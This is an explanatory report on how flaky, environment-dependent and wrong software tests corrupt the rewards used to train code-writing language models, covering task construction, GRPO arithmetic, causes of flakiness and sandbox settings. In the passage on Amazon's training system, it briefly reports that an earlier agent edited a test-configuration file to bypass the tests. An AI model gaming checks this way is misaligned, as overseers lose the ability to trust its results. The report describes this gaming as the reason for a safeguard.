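# Flaky and environment-dependent tests as noisy rewards in code training

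## What is a flaky test, and how do tests become rewards?

A flaky test is a software test that can both pass and fail on the same code in the same declared environment. Flaky tests have long been a nuisance for programmers, and they now matter in machine learning too, because companies and research groups use software tests to train language models that write code. In this training, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a program gives each attempt a numerical score called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. For code, the score usually comes from running tests. When a test's result varies for reasons unrelated to the code, some of the scores are wrong, and the model learns from those too.

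A unit test is a short piece of code that runs one small part of a program and checks the result. For a function that adds two numbers, a test might call it with 2 and 3 and fail unless the answer is 5. A project's tests together form its test suite, which developers run after a change to check whether they broke anything. Besides the project's own files, the suite needs the right version of the programming language, libraries and system tools. Engineers therefore pack all of this into a container image, a frozen copy of a file system from which a machine can start any number of isolated environments with the same contents. An isolated environment for running a model's code is called a sandbox. Processor speed, free memory, the network and the clock can still vary between runs, because the image fixes only the files.

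### From a bug report to a reward

The usual format for tasks taken from real projects comes from *SWE-bench*, a benchmark by Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023). They started with about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) from 12 popular Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. They selected the ones that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue (a bug report or feature request), and that changed the project's tests. Then they ran those tests before and after applying the rest of each pull request and kept only the candidates in which at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

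The human developer's change to the code becomes the task's reference patch, a file that lists the lines to add and remove. Many authors call it the gold patch. The tests that went from failing to passing are the fail-to-pass tests, which check for the bug or missing feature. The pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the change and check that existing behaviour still works. Jimenez and colleagues counted a median of 51 pass-to-pass tests per task.

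*SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) automated the process of turning pull requests into tasks and produced 21,336 tasks from 3,468 repositories, a scale suited to training. The pipeline splits each pull request into a solution patch and a test patch, then runs the tests with and without the solution. A task is valid if at least one test fails without the solution, every test that failed passes with it, and every test that passed without it still passes. These conditions depend on the results observed during validation, so a test whose result varies from run to run can satisfy them by luck and later fail a correct patch.

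*Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a task is used in training at Amazon. The training program starts a sandbox from the task's image, with the repository as it stood before the fix. The model gets the text of the issue, then runs commands and edits files over many turns. It normally has no access to the tests that will grade it. When it stops, the training program extracts a patch, the difference between the edited repository and the original. The patch leaves out changes to test-configuration files, because an earlier agent had used one to bypass the tests. The program then starts a separate grading sandbox from the same image, restores the official tests, applies the patch and runs the suite. Each grading run produces a verdict to accept or reject one patch.

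The verdict becomes a reward of 1 if the patch passes all fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests, and 0 otherwise, a rule that *SWE-Master* (2026) describes as standard. A patch that repairs the bug but fails one test out of sixty therefore scores 0, the same as an empty patch. In the Amazon system, a patch that cannot be applied also scores 0. Infrastructure failures are faults of the sandbox, image, network or scheduler that prevent a valid verdict. The training program retries the ones it recognises instead of scoring them 0, and draws a fresh attempt if the retries produce no verdict.

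Before training starts, Yan and colleagues check that each task's tests pass with the reference patch and fail when the code is unchanged. Without the second check, called the empty-patch check, a model could get the reward for doing nothing. Two tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset that human experts had already reviewed, failed the empty-patch check.

These checks take little effort and are worth running, but they have limits. Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, point out that a pass for the reference patch validates only that patch, and that the same setup may reject another correct one. They also stress that a verdict depends on the image, the network, the installed dependencies and the limits on processor, memory and time, as well as on the patch. Yan and colleagues report that 15 of the 500 reference patches in SWE-bench Verified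 received different verdicts under different execution conditions, 11 of them when the sandbox blocked outgoing network traffic. Human developers wrote and merged all of these patches, so a rejection reflects the conditions more than the code.

Programming-contest problems, the other common source of training tasks, are simpler to grade. The model writes one self-contained program, and the grader runs it on test inputs and compares its output with the expected output. In *CWM* (2025), a solution counts only if it gives the expected output for every test input within the time and memory limits. The usual reward is again 1 or 0, though *RefineRL* (2026) compares it with schemes that give credit for the share of test cases passed before the first failure. A contest program typically doesn't depend on a database or web service, but it still has a time limit, so a program that runs close to that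 limit can pass on a fast machine and fail on a slow one.

### Flaky, environment-dependent and wrong tests

People use the word "flaky" loosely, and three different faults tend to end up under it.

A flaky test, in the strict sense, changes its result while the declared environment stays the same. *On the use of test smells for prediction of flaky tests* (2021) gives the example of a test that fails if a method takes more than two seconds. Suppose the method normally takes one second. The test will nearly always pass, but if another process on the same machine slows the method to two and a half seconds, the test will fail even though the code hasn't changed. Timing is one of several causes of flakiness.

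An environment-dependent test is stable in one configuration but gives a different result in another. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) describes tests that compare an error message with a fixed text, even though the software words that message according to the machine's locale (its language and region setting). Two of the programs studied had a total of 1,081 such tests. These tests pass every time on a machine with the expected locale and can fail every time on a machine with a different one, so repeating them on either machine alone would not reveal the problem.

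Much of the literature puts both under one name. The fuzzing study counts its locale cases as flaky, and Hashemi, Tahir and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Environmental Flakiness in JavaScript Tests*, speak of "environmental flaky tests", whose failures may be constant in a given environment or come and go. It is still useful to keep the two apart, because repeated runs in one place can find a flaky test, while only a change of configuration finds an environment-dependent one. The same project can have both. Hashemi and colleagues saw failures in 66 JavaScript projects when they varied the operating system, the language runtime and the browser; 65 had failures that followed the environment, five had failures with other causes, and four of those belonged to both groups. (They set out to vary the environment, so the ratio is no guide to how common each fault is in general.)

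The remaining fault is a test that is stable but wrong, which may mean it is too strict. *SIExBench* (2026), a benchmark of repairs for software that exposes sensitive information, includes a test that requires the program to replace credentials with exactly three asterisks, so it would reject a fix that hides them just as safely in another way. A test may also be too weak. For example, a test of the adding function that only tries 2 and 2 would accept a program that multiplies.

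Wrong tests are common. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers audited 138 tasks that one of the company's models did not solve consistently, and found material flaws in the tests or the task description in 59.4% of them. That is about 82 tasks, or at least 16% of the benchmark, since the other 362 tasks were not audited. In one flawed task, the tests import a function by a name that the issue never mentions, which causes many valid solutions to fail. By comparison, the 15 reference patches whose verdicts changed with execution conditions make up 3% of the benchmark. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that bad tests are the larger problem in this benchmark. A later audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of the tasks in a successor benchmark, SWE-Bench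 Pro, are broken, some because the tests are too strict and others because the tests let incomplete fixes pass.

Wrong tests are a different problem from tests whose results vary between runs. Rerunning a wrong test gives the same wrong answer, so fixing the problem requires rewriting the test or the task. This report discusses wrong tests again only where the contrast with variable tests is useful.

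### How the reward changes the model

A rollout is one complete attempt by the model at a task, ending in a reward. Many systems that train on such rewards use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, or a variant of it. In GRPO, the model attempts each task several times, the tests score every attempt, and the training step makes attempts that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. Older methods train a second model to estimate how good an average attempt would be. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves a good deal of memory and computation.

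For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

that is, its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. (Implementations usually add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) The update then pushes the probability of everything the model wrote in that rollout up or down in proportion to the advantage, as Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, lay out step by step.

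Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) used groups of ten rollouts to train a 72-billion-parameter model on tasks from SWE-rebench in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*. If three of the ten patches pass, the mean reward is 0.3 and the standard deviation is about 0.46, so each passing rollout gets an advantage of about +1.53 and each failing one about −0.65. If only one passes, it gets +3.0 and the other nine get −0.33 each. In general, with rewards of 0 and 1 and a share p of passing rollouts, the advantage is √((1−p)/p) for a pass and −√(p/(1−p)) for a failure. Rare successes therefore get large positive advantages, and rare failures on an easy task get large negative ones. If all ten rollouts have the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, as Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking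 the Checkers*, their survey of reward errors. Golubev and colleagues drop rollouts with zero advantage.

This arithmetic spreads the effect of an unreliable test in two ways. First, every token (a small unit of text the model writes) in a rollout gets the same advantage, whether it belongs to the decisive edit or to a listing of files. In Golubev and colleagues' setup, a rollout can span dozens of commands and a context of up to 131,000 tokens, and one pass or fail at the end sets the reward for all of it. Second, the mean and standard deviation are calculated from the group's rewards, so one altered reward also shifts the advantages of the other nine rollouts.

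Nothing in the formula depends on whether a reward is correct. A false positive reward is a 1 for an incorrect solution, and a false negative reward is a 0 for a correct one. Rad and colleagues define the corresponding rates as conditional probabilities:

- false positive rate = Pr(r = 1 | the solution is incorrect)
- false negative rate = Pr(r = 0 | the solution is correct)

A false negative rate of 5% means that the tests reject one in twenty correct solutions. On a hard task, where the model seldom finds a correct solution, these rejections may be a very small share of all rollouts. Tests that are too strict produce false negatives, tests that are too weak produce false positives, and flaky tests can produce either.

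### Why a flaky failure matters more in training

*Understanding Flaky Tests* (2019) surveyed 121 developers, and 79% considered flaky tests a moderate to serious problem. *Cross-Project Flakiness* (2026), a study of the OpenStack family of projects, cites an earlier finding that flaky tests take up at least 2.5% of productive developer time in industrial settings.

For developers, rerunning the tests is a good remedy. Ge and Zhang (2026), in *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions*, examined 4.9 million builds from 1,960 Java projects. A build is an automated run that compiles and tests a change. About 3.2% of the builds had run more than once. After excluding the many that had only been waiting for a maintainer's approval, they were left with 52,610, of which 67.73% changed outcome with no change to the code. Developers rerun the builds they already distrust, so this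 figure shows that their distrust is usually justified, not how often builds in general are flaky. A developer can also ignore a failing test when she knows that it has nothing to do with the lines she edited, or that it failed last week too. Hashemi and colleagues built a tool that does something similar automatically, skipping and reporting tests known to fail in certain environments so that the build can continue.

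A training run can't judge whether a test failure is flaky unless somebody builds that in. The runs that Yan and colleagues describe used about 26,000 sandboxes each on average, far too many for a person to review. Their training program retries faults that it recognises as infrastructure failures, but it scores a failed test 0. If the patch was correct, GRPO then lowers the probability of the reasoning and edits that produced it. A flaky failure delays a developer but leaves the code unchanged, whereas in training it changes the model before anyone could notice.

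Golubev and colleagues list among the difficulties of training software agents that "flakiness in tests introduces noise in the reward signal". Before training, they removed tasks whose tests gave inconsistent results over 50 repeated runs. They did not train a second model with those tasks left in, so their results do not show how much the noise would have harmed training. Random errors may partly cancel out over thousands of rollouts, and the harm then depends on how often the errors occur and whether they really are random.

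## What in the code or the tests makes results vary between runs?

A test's result can vary between runs only if it depends on something that varies, such as how quickly a background task finishes, what an earlier test left behind, or whether a remote server replies. The cause matters for training because it affects how often the test gives a wrong result and whether failures occur one at a time or in batches. Luo, Hariri and colleagues sorted the causes into ten categories in *An Empirical Analysis of Flaky Tests* (2014), and most later studies start from their list.

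### Short waits and racing threads

An asynchronous call starts a piece of work and returns at once, while the work carries on in the background. A test that makes such a call has to wait before it checks the result, and the easy way is to wait for a fixed time:

```
server.start()               # returns immediately
sleep(2 seconds)
assert server.is_online()
```

A test that waits two seconds for a server to start will pass if the server is up by then and fail if it isn't. Luo and colleagues found a test like this in HBase, an open-source database. HBase's developers replaced the fixed wait with one that ends when the server responds, and set a three-minute limit for the whole test. Luo and colleagues studied 74 fixes for this kind of problem, and 20 of them only added or lengthened a fixed wait. None of the 20 removed the problem completely, because on a slow enough machine the server can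 take longer to start than any fixed wait allows.

Some tests have very tight time limits. *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python* (Gruber, Lukasczyk and colleagues, 2021) describes a test that fails unless the program calls a certain function within 0.01 seconds. Another test in the paper failed because it took 201.15 milliseconds and the limit was 200.

A race is a related fault. Many programs run several threads, which are sequences of instructions that execute at the same time and share memory. The result may then depend on which thread gets to the shared data first:

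```
thread A:   for key in settings:
                copy(key)

thread B:   settings.add("timeout", 30)
```

If one thread adds an entry to shared data while another thread is looping over that data, the program stops with an error. If the entry is added before the loop starts or after it ends, no error occurs. The operating system schedules the threads, and the timing varies between runs. Luo and colleagues found this race in Hive, a data-warehouse program, where it made several tests fail intermittently. The developers fixed it by adding a lock, which lets only one thread use the shared data at a time.

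The fault in Hive was in the program, not the tests, which is fairly common. In *Understanding Flaky Tests*, Mozilla developers reviewed 200 flaky tests they had repaired, and for 34% of the concurrency cases they had needed to examine the program's code. Luo and colleagues found that 38 of 161 fixes (24%) changed the program as well as the test, and nearly all of those repaired a real bug.

A flaky failure can be the correct result. Suppose a model's patch introduces a race condition that makes the tests fail in one run out of five. The patch is wrong, so the failing run gives the correct result and the four passing runs are false positives. A training program that reran the tests until they passed would reward the model for introducing the bug.

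### State left behind by earlier tests

The tests in a suite usually run one after another in the same sandbox, and often in the same process, so they can share variables, files and databases. An order-dependent test is one whose result depends on which other tests ran before it. There are two ways for this to happen. In one, an earlier test breaks a later one:

```
currency = "EUR"             # shared by all tests

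test_a:   currency = "USD"
          assert format(5) == "5 USD"

test_b:   assert format(5) == "5 EUR"
```

Here `test_b` passes when it runs alone or before `test_a` but fails when it runs after it, because `test_a` changes the currency and does not change it back. Gruber and colleagues call `test_b` a victim and `test_a` a polluter.

In the other, a later test needs an earlier one:

```
test_c:   write("data.txt", "hello")
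          assert exists("data.txt")

test_d:   assert read("data.txt") == "hello"
```

Now `test_d` fails when it runs alone and passes only after `test_c` has created the file. A test like `test_d` is called a brittle, and `test_c` is its state-setter. In Hadoop, a system for storing and processing large amounts of data, several tests read a file that another test wrote. The developers had wrongly assumed that the writing test would always run first.

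An order-dependent test can change its result when the order or selection of tests changes. A change outside the project can cause this. When Java moved from version 6 to version 7, JUnit, a widely used Java test framework, began to find tests in a different order, and suites with hidden dependencies could start to fail. A grader that runs only the tests it needs for a verdict may skip the state-setter of a brittle test, and the brittle test will then fail for every patch. An order-dependent test can be completely stable when the same tests run in the same order, so repeating the suite unchanged will not expose it.

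Tests can also use up something that later tests need. A resource leak occurs when a program takes a resource, such as a database connection or an open file, and doesn't give it back:

```
test_1 to test_10:   c = database.connect()     # no call to close()

test_11:             c = database.connect()
                     assert c.ok
```

Suppose the database accepts ten connections at a time. Then `test_11` passes only if the garbage collector, the part of the language's runtime that clears away unused objects, has already closed one of the first ten. The program doesn't normally control when the garbage collector runs. In one of Luo and colleagues' cases, from the Archiva project, a test could open a file only if the garbage collector had already collected an earlier reader of the same file.

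### Random numbers, clocks, ordering and rounding

Some tests involve chance directly. Gruber and colleagues give an example from a library for card and dice games:

```
deck = new_deck()
top = deck.top
deck.shuffle()
assert deck.top != top
```

A test that shuffles a deck of cards and checks that the top card has changed will fail whenever the shuffle leaves the same card on top. With 52 different cards and a fair shuffle, that happens on average once in 52 runs, even though the code is correct. A random number generator computes its numbers from a starting value called the seed, so a developer can make the test repeatable by fixing the seed. This is harder in machine-learning programs, which may draw random numbers from several libraries, each with its own seed. *Test Flakiness' Causes, Detection, Impact and Responses* (Rasheed, Tahir and colleagues, 2022), a review of 651 academic and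 practitioner sources, describes tests that train a small model on a small dataset and check that the result falls within an expected range. A correct program occasionally produces a value outside that range, and the test fails.

The clock can work in much the same way as a random number, because a test suite may start at any moment. Here is a test of a scheduling library, again from Gruber and colleagues:

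```
job = schedule(every 5 minutes)
assert job.next_run - now() >= 1 second
```

One time-dependent test fails if it runs during the last second before a scheduled job is due, which has about a one in 300 chance of happening if the starting time is random. Another common failure occurs around midnight, when a test saves a record under today's date and the date changes before it looks up today's records. By contrast, a test that contains a fixed expiry date is environment-dependent, because it passes every time until that date and fails every time afterwards.

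Other tests compare a list with an expected list when nothing guarantees the order of the items:

```
names = set("a.txt", "b.txt")
assert list(names) == ["a.txt", "b.txt"]

assert list_directory("archive") == ["a.txt", "b.txt"]
```

A set is a collection without a defined order. Since version 3.3, Python has by default used a new random seed to arrange text items in a set each time it starts, as a security measure. The first assertion can therefore pass in one process and fail in the next, but its result won't change if a developer repeats it within the same process. The file system determines the order of the directory listing, so the test fails when `b.txt` comes first. Similarly, a database may return rows in any order unless the query specifies one.

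Rounding is a less obvious source of variation. Computers store most decimal fractions approximately, so the order of additions can affect the last digits of a sum:

```
total = parallel_sum(0.1, 0.2, 0.3)
assert total == 0.6
```

The order in which a program adds floating-point numbers can change the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. If several processors share the work, the order can depend on which one finishes first, so the result can vary between runs. Gruber and colleagues say that floating-point arithmetic cannot cause flakiness in Python, because Python's own arithmetic always gives the same result for the same sequence of operations. That is consistent with Rasheed and colleagues, who describe the problem for accelerators, specialised chips that do many calculations in parallel. A Python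 program that uses such a chip could still be affected.

### Outside services

Finally, a test may rely on a computer that the project's developers don't control:

```
place = geocoder.look_up("Ottawa", timeout = 10 seconds)
assert place.ok
```

Gruber and colleagues found a network-dependent test in a library that turns addresses into coordinates by querying online services. It failed when a service took more than ten seconds to respond. It would also fail if the service were offline, and it would fail every time in a sandbox without network access. Network faults can also be local, such as when a test tries to use a network port that another program on the same machine already occupies. In Luo and colleagues' sample, 60% of the network cases were failures to connect to a remote machine and 40% were faults in handling local connections.

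### Why studies rank the causes differently

Researchers disagree about which of these causes is most common, and much of the disagreement comes from how they find flaky tests.

Luo and colleagues studied fixes for flaky tests. They searched the full history of the Apache Software Foundation's projects for changes whose descriptions contained "intermit" or "flak", and narrowed the 1,129 matches to 486 that probably fixed distinct flaky tests. They inspected 201 of these, from 51 projects, and identified the cause for 161. Asynchronous waiting accounted for 74 fixes (which they report as 45%), concurrency for 32 (20%) and test order for 19 (12%). The other seven categories were smaller, with 11 resource leaks, 10 network faults and only a handful of each of the rest.

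Gruber and colleagues looked for flaky tests in 22,352 Python projects with 876,186 tests by running each project's suite 200 times in the same order and 200 times in random order. They found 7,571 flaky tests (0.86%) in 1,006 projects. They classified 4,461 of these (59%) as order-dependent because their results varied only when the order changed. They then ran the order-dependent tests alone and identified 3,168 victims, which pass alone, and 738 brittles, which fail alone. The rest could not run separately, mostly because the framework failed to find them again by name.

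Another 2,158 tests (28%) varied because of what Gruber and colleagues call infrastructure flakiness, meaning faults outside the project's code, such as a failed library installation or a full disk. To identify these tests, they split the 200 same-order runs into ten blocks of 20, with each block on one machine and several hours between blocks. If a test's result changed between blocks but never within one, they attributed the change to infrastructure. This rule is sensible, but it probably also includes tests that varied because a web service was down for an entire block or because the machines differed in some way.

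That left 952 tests, or 13%. The researchers examined 100 of them by hand, each from a different project. The network accounted for 42 and randomness for 37. Asynchronous waiting, the leading cause in the Apache study, accounted for three.

Later studies of repaired flaky tests mostly agree with Luo and colleagues. *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in JavaScript* (2022) attributes 19.6% of fixes to asynchronous waiting and 20.7% to other concurrency faults. In *A Preliminary Study of Fixed Flaky Tests in Rust Projects on GitHub*, Schroeder, Phan and Chen (2025) examined 53 repaired tests and found that asynchronous waiting and concurrency were again the most common causes.

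In *Flaky Tests in a Large Industrial Database Management System*, Berndt, Bach and Baltes (2026) studied 559 resolved reports of flaky tests in SAP HANA, a commercial database. Concurrency was the most common cause, at 23%, followed by timeouts at 16%. Many of the timeouts occurred because developers had given each of the larger tests its own time limit, close to the test's average running time, so a somewhat slow run could fail. Timeout reports fell sharply after SAP switched to a single global limit in early 2024. The researchers had three language models assign the causes and compared a sample with human labels. Agreement was decent but far from perfect, mainly because many reports fitted more than one category.

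| Cause | Luo and colleagues: 161 fixes, Apache | Schroeder and colleagues: 53 fixes, Rust | Berndt and colleagues: 559 fixed reports, SAP HANA | Gruber and colleagues: 7,571 tests found by rerunning, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asynchronous waiting | 45% | 34% | 9% | under 1% |
| Concurrency | 20% | 25% | 23% | under 1% |
| Test order | 12% | none listed | 8% | 59% |
| Network | 6% | 9% | under 1% | about 5% |
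| Randomness | 2% | 6% | 1% | about 5% |
| Infrastructure | no category | excluded | about 5% | 28% |

(The small figures for Python are estimates, which apply the shares in the hand-examined sample to the 13% from which it came. For SAP HANA, infrastructure combines the study's "test framework" and "environment" categories.)

Repair studies cover only the flaky tests that developers noticed and thought worth fixing. A test that fails every few days because its wait is too short annoys developers until somebody repairs it. A victim that always runs before its polluter never fails, so nobody has a reason to look at it. Gruber and colleagues exposed such tests by shuffling the test order, which few projects do. Infrastructure faults are also missing from the repair studies, because a failed library download, for example, leaves nothing to fix in the project's code. Berndt and colleagues suspect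 that their reports understate these faults, because developers tend to report the problems they can address themselves.

The projects also differ. Apache's include many large multithreaded server programs, whereas half of the Python projects had three tests or fewer. The unit of counting matters too, because one polluter can create dozens of victims. Studies that rerun tests count each victim separately, but a developer can repair them all with one change.

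The rerun figures are probably the better guide for training tasks, since people build the tasks from repositories as they are. Even a flaky test that developers eventually repair may stay in a repository for a long time. Luo and colleagues found that 126 of their 161 tests (78%) were flaky from the day they were written, and that a repair took 388 days on average. A task built from a snapshot in that period would contain the unrepaired test. How often each cause produces a wrong verdict depends on the grader. If it runs the whole suite in a fixed order, much of the order-dependent 59% may never show up, while a grader that runs a selection of tests could trigger those failures regularly.

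### Flaky tests that fail together

Counting flaky tests one by one can also be misleading. *Systemic Flakiness* (Parry, Hilton and colleagues, 2025) found that flaky tests often fail in groups, during the same runs and for the same reason. The study used existing records of 24 Java projects, whose test suites had each been run 10,000 times. The records contained 810 flaky tests, in 22 of the projects.

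For each pair of flaky tests, the researchers compared the sets of runs in which the two tests failed, using the Jaccard distance:

J(A, B) = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The distance between two tests is the fraction of runs in which only one of them failed, out of all the runs in which at least one did. If one test fails in runs 52, 901 and 5810, and another fails in those three and two more, the distance is 2/5 = 0.4. The distance ranges from 0, if the tests always failed together, to 1, if they never did. A clustering program then grouped tests with small distances between them.

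Of the 810 flaky tests, 606 (75%) belonged to a cluster of tests that tended to fail in the same runs. The 45 clusters averaged 13.5 tests each, and the tests in a cluster typically came from two or three parts of the test code. In one example, two tests of a login feature failed in the same eight runs out of 10,000, both because a server refused the connection. Tests that fail so rarely are unlikely to fail together by chance.

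Only ten of the 22 projects had any clusters, and three large projects (Alluxio, HBase and Spring Boot) accounted for 402 of the 606 clustered tests. In a typical project, the share of flaky tests that fall in clusters may therefore be much lower than 75%.

The researchers read the error messages to find what each cluster had in common. Network trouble was a cause in 25 of the 45 clusters, and some other outside dependency, such as a library or web service, in 14. Five involved files that an earlier test had left behind, and four involved time limits. HBase appears in both Java studies, which allows a check on the rankings above. Of the 23 HBase fixes that Luo and colleagues inspected, ten addressed asynchronous waiting and one addressed the network. In the repeated runs, network trouble was a cause in six of HBase's nine clusters. The two teams studied different versions and may have labelled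 similar faults differently, but the contrast suggests that the method used to find flaky tests affects the ranking even within one project.

Clustering has mixed consequences for training. If a patch must pass every test, 13 tests that always fail together do no more harm than one, so treating the tests as independent overestimates how often the suite fails. But a network fault can affect many sandboxes at once, and correct patches in the same training batch may then fail together. These errors are less likely to cancel out than errors that affect each rollout separately.

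### Tests written by AI agents

AI agents now write many tests, and these seem somewhat more prone to flakiness than human ones. *Beyond Test Presence* (Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues, 2026) compared Python test files from pull requests by agents and by human developers, searching for calls that often lead to flakiness, such as fixed waits, random numbers, reading the clock, opening files and using the network. In samples of 24,941 files each, the agents' files averaged 0.41 such calls and the human files averaged 0.30. Most of the difference came from random numbers and clock readings (5.2% against 3.1%) and from opening files (4.4% against 3.5%). Fixed waits were slightly more common in the human files.

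This is weak evidence about flakiness, because a test can open a file or use a seeded random number and still give the same result every time. Jhanglani and colleagues planned to run a sample of the suspicious tests 100 times each, but report no results. The samples may also differ in how much test code they contain, since the program recognised assertions in 4,046 of the agents' files and only 1,730 of the human ones.

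Berndt, Bach and colleagues (2026), in *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests*, asked two language models from 2024, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, to extend the test suites of four database systems, and ran each new test 30 times. They found 115 flaky tests. In 72 of these (63%), all for DuckDB, the model wrote a query that didn't ask for sorted results and then compared the rows with a list in a fixed order. The existing tests of DuckDB and SQLite had shown no flakiness in 30 runs. Still, well under 1% of the new tests were flaky for every system, and for MySQL one of the two models produced a smaller share of flaky tests than the human developers had. Newer models may avoid some of these mistakes, particularly if they can run their tests several times before submitting them.

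The models also copied flakiness from the examples in their prompts. Some existing SAP HANA tests used a function that increased a counter and never reset it, so a test could pass the first time and fail the next. Both models reused the function in new tests, which then had the same problem. To measure the effect, the researchers added a line to existing tests that made them fail at random half the time, then asked the models for more tests. GPT-4o copied the line into 69% of its new tests for SAP HANA and 42% of those for MySQL, and Mistral Large copied it into 78% and 58%. The researchers think the models relied more on the examples for SAP HANA because its source code is private and was not in their training data. They advise developers to fix flaky tests before showing them to a model.

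## How does the machine running the tests change the result?

An environment-dependent test looks reliable on any one machine, so a team may not notice that the result depends on how the machine is set up. In training, the same patch can receive a reward of 1 in one company's system and 0 in another's, or start to receive 0 after an engineer changes a default setting.

### What each setting can break

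Many teams block outbound network access, partly because a model could otherwise download the published fix for the bug. This breaks tests that fetch web pages, and it can break all the tests in a project that downloads libraries when its tests start. Ding and colleagues found one Go task whose reference patch passed every run with those downloads available and failed every run without them.

A CPU quota caps the total processor time a sandbox may use, while core affinity restricts it to particular cores. A program in a sandbox with a quota of one CPU can often still detect all the machine's cores. If it starts one worker for each of 96 cores, those workers share one core's worth of processor time, and each runs very slowly.

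A test that waits a fixed time can fail because the processor is slow. In the earlier example, a test waits two seconds for a server to start. Suppose the server needs 0.6 seconds of processor time. With a full core, it is ready well within two seconds and the test passes. With a quarter of a core, it needs about 2.4 seconds, and the test fails nearly every time. With about 0.3 of a core, it needs two seconds, and the test could pass or fail. So the same test can look reliable, flaky or broken, depending on the processor. This seems to be common among flaky tests. In *The Effects of Computational Resources on Flaky Tests* (2023), researchers ran the tests of 52 projects under 27 combinations of processor and memory settings, and found that the settings affected 46.5% of the flaky tests.

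When the programs in a sandbox together exceed its memory limit, the operating system kills one of them. If it kills the test run, the remaining tests produce no results, and the grader normally counts a required test without a result as a failure. Shared memory, which programs use to exchange data, can have a separate and much smaller limit.

A time limit can also end a test run early. One of Amazon's graders stopped test runs after 300 seconds, because its requests left out the time limit and the sandbox software applied its own default. When Yan and colleagues graded the affected reference patches again with a limit of 1,800 seconds, they passed. (The company's training runs on SWE-bench Verified already specified 1,800 seconds, so this mistake did not affect them.)

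The user account matters because sandboxes often run everything as root, the administrator account, which can normally read any file. Here is a test that passes for an ordinary user and fails for root:

```
forbid_reading("secret.txt")
assert read("secret.txt") fails
```

If an engineer fixes the hash seed, which determines the order of text items in a Python set, a test that depends on that order stops being flaky. It passes every time or fails every time, depending on the seed. The time zone can have a similar effect. Computers usually count time in seconds from the start of 1970 in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). The following test therefore passes in a sandbox set to UTC but fails in one set to New York time, where that moment fell on the evening of 31 December 1969.

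```
assert format_time(0) == "1970-01-01 00:00"
```

Finally, the calendar date can change the result even if no test mentions a date. An image may contain a security certificate, and tests that use the certificate can start to fail once it expires.

### Amazon's experiment with eight settings

To find out how often such settings matter in practice, Yan and colleagues graded the 500 reference patches of SWE-bench Verified under many different conditions. They gave each of eight settings two possible levels:

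| Setting | One level | The other level |
|---|---|---|
| CPU quota | no cap | one CPU |
| Core affinity | all cores | one core |
| Memory limit | four times the amount requested | the amount requested |
| Outbound network | open | blocked |
| User | root | ordinary user |
| Shared memory | 64 MiB | 1 GiB |
| Hash seed | not set | 0 |
| Time zone | the image's own (UTC) | one of ten others |

(A gibibyte, or GiB, is about 1.07 billion bytes, and a MiB is 1/1,024 of that. Most tasks requested 2 GiB of memory, and those from two heavier projects requested 4.)

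Eight settings with two levels each have 256 possible combinations, and running all of them for 500 tasks would have been expensive. The researchers chose 16 of the 256 using a fractional factorial design, a method that statisticians developed for experiments with many variables. They let the first four settings in the table take all 16 of their possible combinations, and calculated the other four from these. If + stands for one level of a setting and − for the other, the sign for the user is the product of the signs for core affinity, memory and network:

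| Core affinity | Memory | Network | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | + |
| + | + | − | − |
| + | − | + | − |
| + | − | − | + |
| − | + | + | − |
| − | + | − | + |
| − | − | + | + |
| − | − | − | − |

Each row occurs twice, once with each CPU quota. In the four rows where the user is +, each of the other three settings is + twice and − twice, and the same is true of the four rows where the user is −. So if patches fail more often with one type of user, neither memory alone nor the network alone can explain the difference, because both groups have the same mix of memory limits and network access. Every pair of settings is balanced this way, and each comparison uses the results of all 16 combinations. Changing one setting at a time would need only nine configurations, but each comparison would use only two of them.

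Leaving out 240 combinations makes some results ambiguous. If a test failed only under a particular combination of core affinity, memory and network, the failures could look like an effect of the user setting. The design also can't fully separate the joint effects of pairs of settings, because the 28 pairs fall into seven groups of four, and the pairs within each group have the same pattern of signs. Yan and colleagues dealt with this by checking the logs by hand for every verdict that changed.

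They graded each reference patch twice in each of the 16 combinations and four more times in a standard configuration with two CPUs and 8 GiB of memory. They also graded an empty patch twice in four of the combinations. That makes 22,000 gradings in all.

Of the 500 tasks, 481 were stable, 15 were condition-dependent, two failed consistently because of problems with their images, and two were flaky. Outbound network access accounted for 11 of the 15 condition-dependent tasks, and the CPU quota or core affinity accounted for the other four. The memory limit, user, shared memory, hash seed and time zone accounted for none.

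This is reassuring about the less obvious settings, but only for these patches and a set of vetted Python tasks. A model's patch may be sensitive to settings that don't affect the reference patch. Yan and colleagues saw verdicts change with the user account when an agent's patch installed substitute packages. They did not vary the date, the time limit or the image in this experiment. The count of two flaky tasks is probably too low, since a test that fails once in 100 runs has only about a 30% chance of failing at least once in 36 gradings.

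The researchers also checked 2,401 tasks from SWE-Gym, a larger collection of Python tasks intended for training. The verdict depended on the conditions for 115 of them (4.79%). This count excludes seven tasks whose repeated gradings disagreed in the standard configuration and 20 that differed in other ways. Four of the CPU cases may have been chance variation between runs, and without them the share is 4.62%. Both shares are higher than the 3% for SWE-bench Verified, but that set has only 500 tasks, so the difference could be due to chance.

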